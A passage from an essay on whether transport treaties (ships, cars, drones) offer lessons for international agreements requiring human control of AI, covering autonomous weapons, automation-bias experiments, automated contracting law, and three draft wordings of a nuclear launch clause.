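IMO chose to go slowly with the MASS Code by starting with a voluntary version. The U.S. Coast Guard expects the trial phase to identify areas "where the evidence demonstrates a need for amendments". IMO's record supports this approach. The Code later dropped IMO's four degrees of autonomy, and if IMO had put them into a binding treaty in 2019, governments might still be trying to remove them.

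Experts' poor record of prediction can also be an argument for waiting. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Treaty drafters are unlikely to do better, and a prediction is harder to retract once it is in a treaty. The FIA similarly calls the 2026 vehicle rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

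Critics can answer that bad forecasts are also a reason to act early and revise often, as the parties to the ozone treaty did. The ICRC argues that once autonomous weapons are in wide use, their risks will be "far harder to contain". Outside war, if automated cars are as much safer as Waymo's figures suggest, a country that keeps them out for years while it settles the meaning of "driver" will have more injuries than if it had let them in. Slow rulemaking also encourages workarounds. Without common rules, owners of autonomous ships relied on what gCaptain calls "experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements". The same article describes the plan for binding rules by 2032 as a compressed timetable for an industry used to measuring such changes in decades.

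Whether delay protects anyone depends largely on which rule applies in the meantime. While ICAO spent years on its standards, a state could refuse entry to a foreign drone, and a strict reading of the 1968 Road Convention required a driver in every car until the parties changed the text. In those cases, waiting left a person in charge. No treaty requires a person to approve each target, so while the CCW's parties wait, armies can field any weapon they believe the general law allows. The case for waiting is therefore considerably weaker for weapons than for ships or cars.

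It does not fully hold for cars either. The 1949 Road Convention still binds the United States and requires cars to have a driver, yet Waymo runs cars there with no one at the wheel.

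## Whether the transport record carries over to AI agreements

How far the history of cars, aircraft and ships can guide agreements on AI depends on why governments wanted a person involved. Waymo's passengers lose little without a human driver, provided the car drives safely and somebody pays for any harm it causes. But a nuclear launch that no person had decided on would trouble many people, even if the software had read the situation correctly and the government accepted full responsibility.

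### Why a treaty might require a person

Agreements usually require a human operator for safety. When governments wrote the transport treaties, a trained person was the best available means of avoiding collisions. Governments may also want someone to answer for the result, or believe that a person should make certain decisions even if a machine could make them well.

One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the requirement for a person would still have a purpose if a machine did the task better than any qualified person and its owner accepted all liability for it. If it would not, governments wanted the person for safety or answerability. The look-out rule at sea would have no purpose left. The driver requirement would have very little, since somebody would still have to help the injured after a crash. A rule that only a person may order a nuclear strike would keep its whole purpose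 for anyone who thinks the decision belongs to people.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) divide the reasons more finely in *Humans in the Loop*. The roles they list for a person in an automated decision include correcting errors, keeping the system resilient, justifying the outcome, protecting the dignity of those affected and being accountable. Correction and resilience are forms of safety. Dignity comes closest to the belief that a person should decide, although it concerns the people affected by the decision rather than the person making it.

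Transport bodies set performance standards to replace what the human operator contributed to safety. WP.29 compares an automated car with a competent and careful human driver, and IMO compares an autonomous ship with a conventional one. They also moved some of the operator's accountability to manufacturers for cars and to a master ashore for ships. The work is unfinished, but nothing in principle prevents governments from completing it.

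Neither a performance standard nor a shift in liability works if the point of the rule is that a person decides. A performance standard measures whether the outcome was good, not who chose it. If governments agreed that a launch system need only perform as well as a competent and careful president, they would have abandoned the requirement rather than adapted it. Shifting liability would not help either, because the person held liable would not have made the choice.

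The wording of a rule can be a poor guide to the reason behind it. In 2011, ICAO refused on safety grounds to let technology replace the pilot's responsibility, so better technology could overcome the objection, even though the refusal reads like a matter of principle. The nuclear statements promise human control but mostly don't give a reason. A government that worried only about false alarms could decide that its promise no longer applied once the software became reliable enough. Governments that intend a more lasting commitment should write the reason into the text, since interpreters have to read a treaty in light of its purpose.

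### Governments that want only lawful results

Some governments, including the United States, value human judgment in war only as a means to lawful results, and the CCW text of September 2026 gives it the same purpose. If a weapon complied with the law more reliably than soldiers do, armies could test it, certify it and use it without an operator, much as road regulators have allowed cars without drivers.

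The main difficulty in applying the transport record to AI agreements is measurement. A road regulator can count injuries per million miles. An army could likewise count how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, but it could not count disproportionate attacks as easily, because experienced commanders may disagree about which attacks were disproportionate. Engineers could make a machine consistent by training it to match the commanders' average opinion, but that would not settle whether the average opinion was right.

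No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody can check a simulated nuclear attack against real ones the way a carmaker checks a simulator against real driving. Even a government that cares only about results would lack the evidence to justify replacing the president with a program in launch decisions.

Responsibility is also harder to transfer in war, because a company cannot go to prison for a massacre, and convicting a commander is fair only if the commander could have foreseen what the weapon would do.

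These replies show that replacing the person would be hard, but they don't show that the governments are wrong about what judgment is for. The governments' view is also convincing for some weapons. The transport methods would suit an interceptor that shoots down missiles over open sea well, because its accuracy can be measured and few people mind that no one approved the shot.

Negotiators still have to find wording for governments that disagree about why a human operator is required. Vague wording might work for a while, as the word "deemed" has in the 1968 Road Convention. It would fail once a machine passed every test, because some governments would want to drop the operator and others would object that the requirement never depended on test results.

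### Contracts that no person reviewed

Contract law looks like a counterexample, because the requirement for a human decision was dropped with little resistance. A contract depends on expressions of will, such as an offer and its acceptance, and software probably has no will to express. Yet under Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a contract between automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what they did.

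UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, built on this in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation (UNCITRAL, 2025). The commission took up the subject in 2021 and adopted the text in July 2024. That December, the General Assembly recommended it to all states without a vote (UN General Assembly, *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024).

Suppose a bakery's purchasing software orders 500 tonnes of flour instead of 50. Under Article 5 of the model law, the order is not void just because nobody checked it. Unless the bakery and the mill agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes the order to the bakery because it used the software for purchasing, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the mill may not rely on the order if the bakery could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery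 had not expected it. Article 10 prevents a company from excusing a breach of the law merely because it used software.

Road negotiators have nothing as clear as Article 7 for the duties of an absent driver, but contract law had an easier task. A trader who lets software buy flour accepts a risk, the loss is usually money, and a court can order compensation. Contract law protects people's power to bind themselves, and delegating to software is one way to use that power. A nuclear strike harms people who never consented to the risk, and no court can reverse it. Article 7 would determine only whom to attribute the launch to.

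### A person in name only

Even a treaty that still requires a human operator can lose what governments wanted from that person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can settle on an operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

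Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that this account leaves out the control room's designers and the managers who had let problems with a pipe continue for weeks.

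In a newer case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. The driver did have a duty to watch the road, but a treaty that requires only a person in the seat or at the console may provide someone to blame without improving safety.

Experiments give some idea of how often a person would catch a machine's mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more in which they could not see every feature of the aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

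In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told them the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more deferential than none. The rate of switching on AI advice also varied with skill, from more than 25 percent among people who had failed every practice round to 18 percent among those with perfect scores. These differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

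Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, directly measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9 percent. These are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When they analysed only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

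Training could plausibly explain the gap, but the study could not establish that it did. The cadets were volunteers and answered three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. The task also tested only whether people accept bad advice, not whether they fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, which matters at least as much in a warning centre.

The cadets and the civilians both rejected correct recommendations in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues connect this tendency with the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified an airliner. They also cite a review which found that people wrongly defer to a machine more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so an officer who has seen a warning system be right for ten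 years may be the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

The 2023 political declaration and the CCW's draft both call in general terms for measures against automation bias, but neither defines when a person has stopped exercising judgement. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine together as one system, instead of assuming that adding a person is enough. A treaty that did this would specify what the person sees, how long they have, and how well they must perform when the machine is wrong.

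### Rules that conduct has overtaken

Governments may also stop following a requirement without repealing it. *Change Without Consent* (Crootof, 2016) gives the example of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, which prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before getting its passengers and crew to safety. Submarines have little room for survivors and are vulnerable on the surface, and in the Second World War navies on both sides sank merchant ships without warning.

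The Nuremberg tribunal sentenced the German admiral Karl Dönitz to ten years in prison, but none of that time was for unrestricted submarine warfare, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*. Governments have not concluded a treaty specifically on submarines since. They seldom use the formal grounds for ending a treaty on the law of war, according to the institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, so old rules remain formally in force. Crootof's 2019 chapter on treaties and new technology is titled "Jurisprudential Space Junk".

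Some rules depend on decisions happening at human speed, even though they don't mention people. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to consult before an activity that might harmfully interfere with others in space. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, this requirement assumed that operators would have time to talk, but automated systems now decide in a fraction of a second to move a satellite out of the way.

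Crootof argues that customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it, can change a treaty without every party's consent. Crootof expects this to make treaties harder to ignore, because a state can put forward a convenient reading of a treaty by itself but has to win over other states to show that custom has changed.

The argument works best for conduct that others can see, such as sinking ships or sending an empty lorry across a border. Nuclear command is secret, so if a government quietly let software take over part of a launch decision, other states could neither accept the change nor object to it. No custom could form, and the promise of human control would remain in place even though it was no longer true.

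*International Law Does Not Compute* (Maas 2019) considers whether AI will develop, displace or destroy international law. New technology can affect law directly, by creating things or behaviour that the drafters did not foresee, or indirectly, by changing what governments want. Driverless cars are an example of the direct effect, and the transport regimes mostly developed in response, by adding rules and adjusting old ones. A missile too fast for a human defender has the indirect effect, because it makes governments less willing to keep a person in the loop. This indirect pressure seems more likely to destroy a rule, as it did with the submarine rule.

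Maas uses "displacement" chiefly to mean that AI could take over legal work itself, a possibility that *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021) explores further. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes another kind, in which contracts between armies and AI companies set limits that treaties do not. After a dispute over such limits, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported. A contract can impose a human-operator requirement much faster than a treaty, but other governments have no say in it, and the army can switch suppliers.

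### One launch clause in three versions

Treaty drafters can guard against some of these failures, though each safeguard has a drawback. Suppose the nuclear-armed states agree on a clause about launch decisions, and ten years later one of them installs a new AI system. The system combines radar and satellite data and reports whether an attack is under way. It shows the president a single recommended response, and one approval sends the order to the missile crews. If the president does not answer within eight minutes, the system sends an order that the president signed in peacetime.

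The shortest version of the clause resembles the existing nuclear statements:

> Each party shall maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This clause rules out a system that launches on its own authority but permits nearly everything described here. The president approves the order, and the government can argue that the peacetime signature was also a human decision. *Treaty Stasis* offers a respectable defence of short wording, arguing that treaties built on general principles supply a framework for capabilities their text never mentions. But the parties have to fill in that framework together, and this clause gives them no occasion to do so.

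A second version lists functions and sets a test:

> A person shall assess whether an attack is under way, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and authorize each launch order. A person performs one of these functions only if, at that time, he or she can consult evidence that no automated system selected, has the time and authority to refuse, and has passed a yearly exercise that includes false warnings.

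The false warnings would show whether people catch the machine's mistakes, which is roughly what the West Point study measured. An officer who sees only the system's conclusion would fail the test because he would have no other evidence to check it against. The peacetime order is unlawful because nobody decides at the time. A president would also have to take part in the exercise, and few would want to.

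The weakness of the launch clause is that its list of functions leaves out choosing which options to show the president. The system may therefore lawfully present just one, although that choice could shape the decision more than anything else the software does. Fixed lists often have such gaps. The Arms Trade Treaty applies to eight categories of weapon, most of them taken from an older voluntary register, and Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2018) point out that it has no provisions on transfers of technology. Adding a function to the launch clause would require an amendment, which by default would bind only the parties that joined it.

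The third version separates a fixed core from an annex that the parties can adjust:

An agreement could provide that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons, and only in response to events known to that person at the time. No party could treat a machine's performance or an order given in advance as meeting this requirement. An annex would list the functions that support the decision, with a test for each, and the parties would review it every year. A change that adds a function or tightens a test would bind each party that does not object within six months. Any other change to the annex, and any change to the rule on human decisions, would require the written consent of every party.

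The second sentence of paragraph 1 is meant to prevent a deeming clause like the one for driverless cars. Silence can make the annex stricter but never looser. If the annex begins with the functions and tests of the second version, the three clauses compare as follows.

| What the new system does | Bare "human control" | Listed functions with a test | Fixed core with an annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares that an attack is under way | Permitted | Permitted only as advice to an officer who passes the test | The same |
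| Shows the president one option | Permitted | Permitted, because the list omits it | Permitted until the parties add it to the annex |
| Sends the order after one approval | Permitted | Permitted if the president passes the test | The same, if the president knows of the events |
| Sends a peacetime order when the president is silent | Arguable | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| How governments could loosen the rule later | By restating what "control" means | By an amendment among those that join it | Only with every party's written consent |

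The third version works best for the single recommendation, because the parties could add the choice of options to the annex within months of learning about it. However, the state that owns the system could object, and the change would then not bind it. Adjustments to the ozone treaty bind even the parties that oppose them, but nuclear powers would almost certainly refuse such a rule. An annex also works only if governments keep using it. According to an essay in Lawfare, arms control bodies have updated their lists of controlled technologies in the past, but existing regimes are now failing to adapt and need political will to recover.

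Paragraph 1 would cause trouble for Britain, where each prime minister leaves sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Drafters could allow an advance order if it goes to a person who knows what has happened and can refuse. That exception would not cover a state that relies on automatic retaliation to deter a first strike, and such a state would probably not sign.

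Permanently requiring a person also has a drawback if machines become better than officers at recognizing false alarms. The experiments suggest that people often reject correct advice, and in a warning centre the correct advice may be that nobody is attacking. Paragraph 1 applies only to a decision to *use* nuclear weapons, so a party could let software delay or block a launch as long as it never starts one. Generals might object that an enemy who broke into the software could then stop them from launching.

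Even with paragraph 2, the parties can always change their treaty if they all agree, and according to Crootof, later custom might change it without the agreement of every party. The paragraph prevents only changes made by a few governments agreeing among themselves, or made while most governments say nothing.

The bare clause is the only one of the three that resembles anything nuclear-armed states have already accepted. The easiest way to improve it would be to add a yearly meeting at which each government explains which functions it still gives to people. Governments could attend without accepting a definition.
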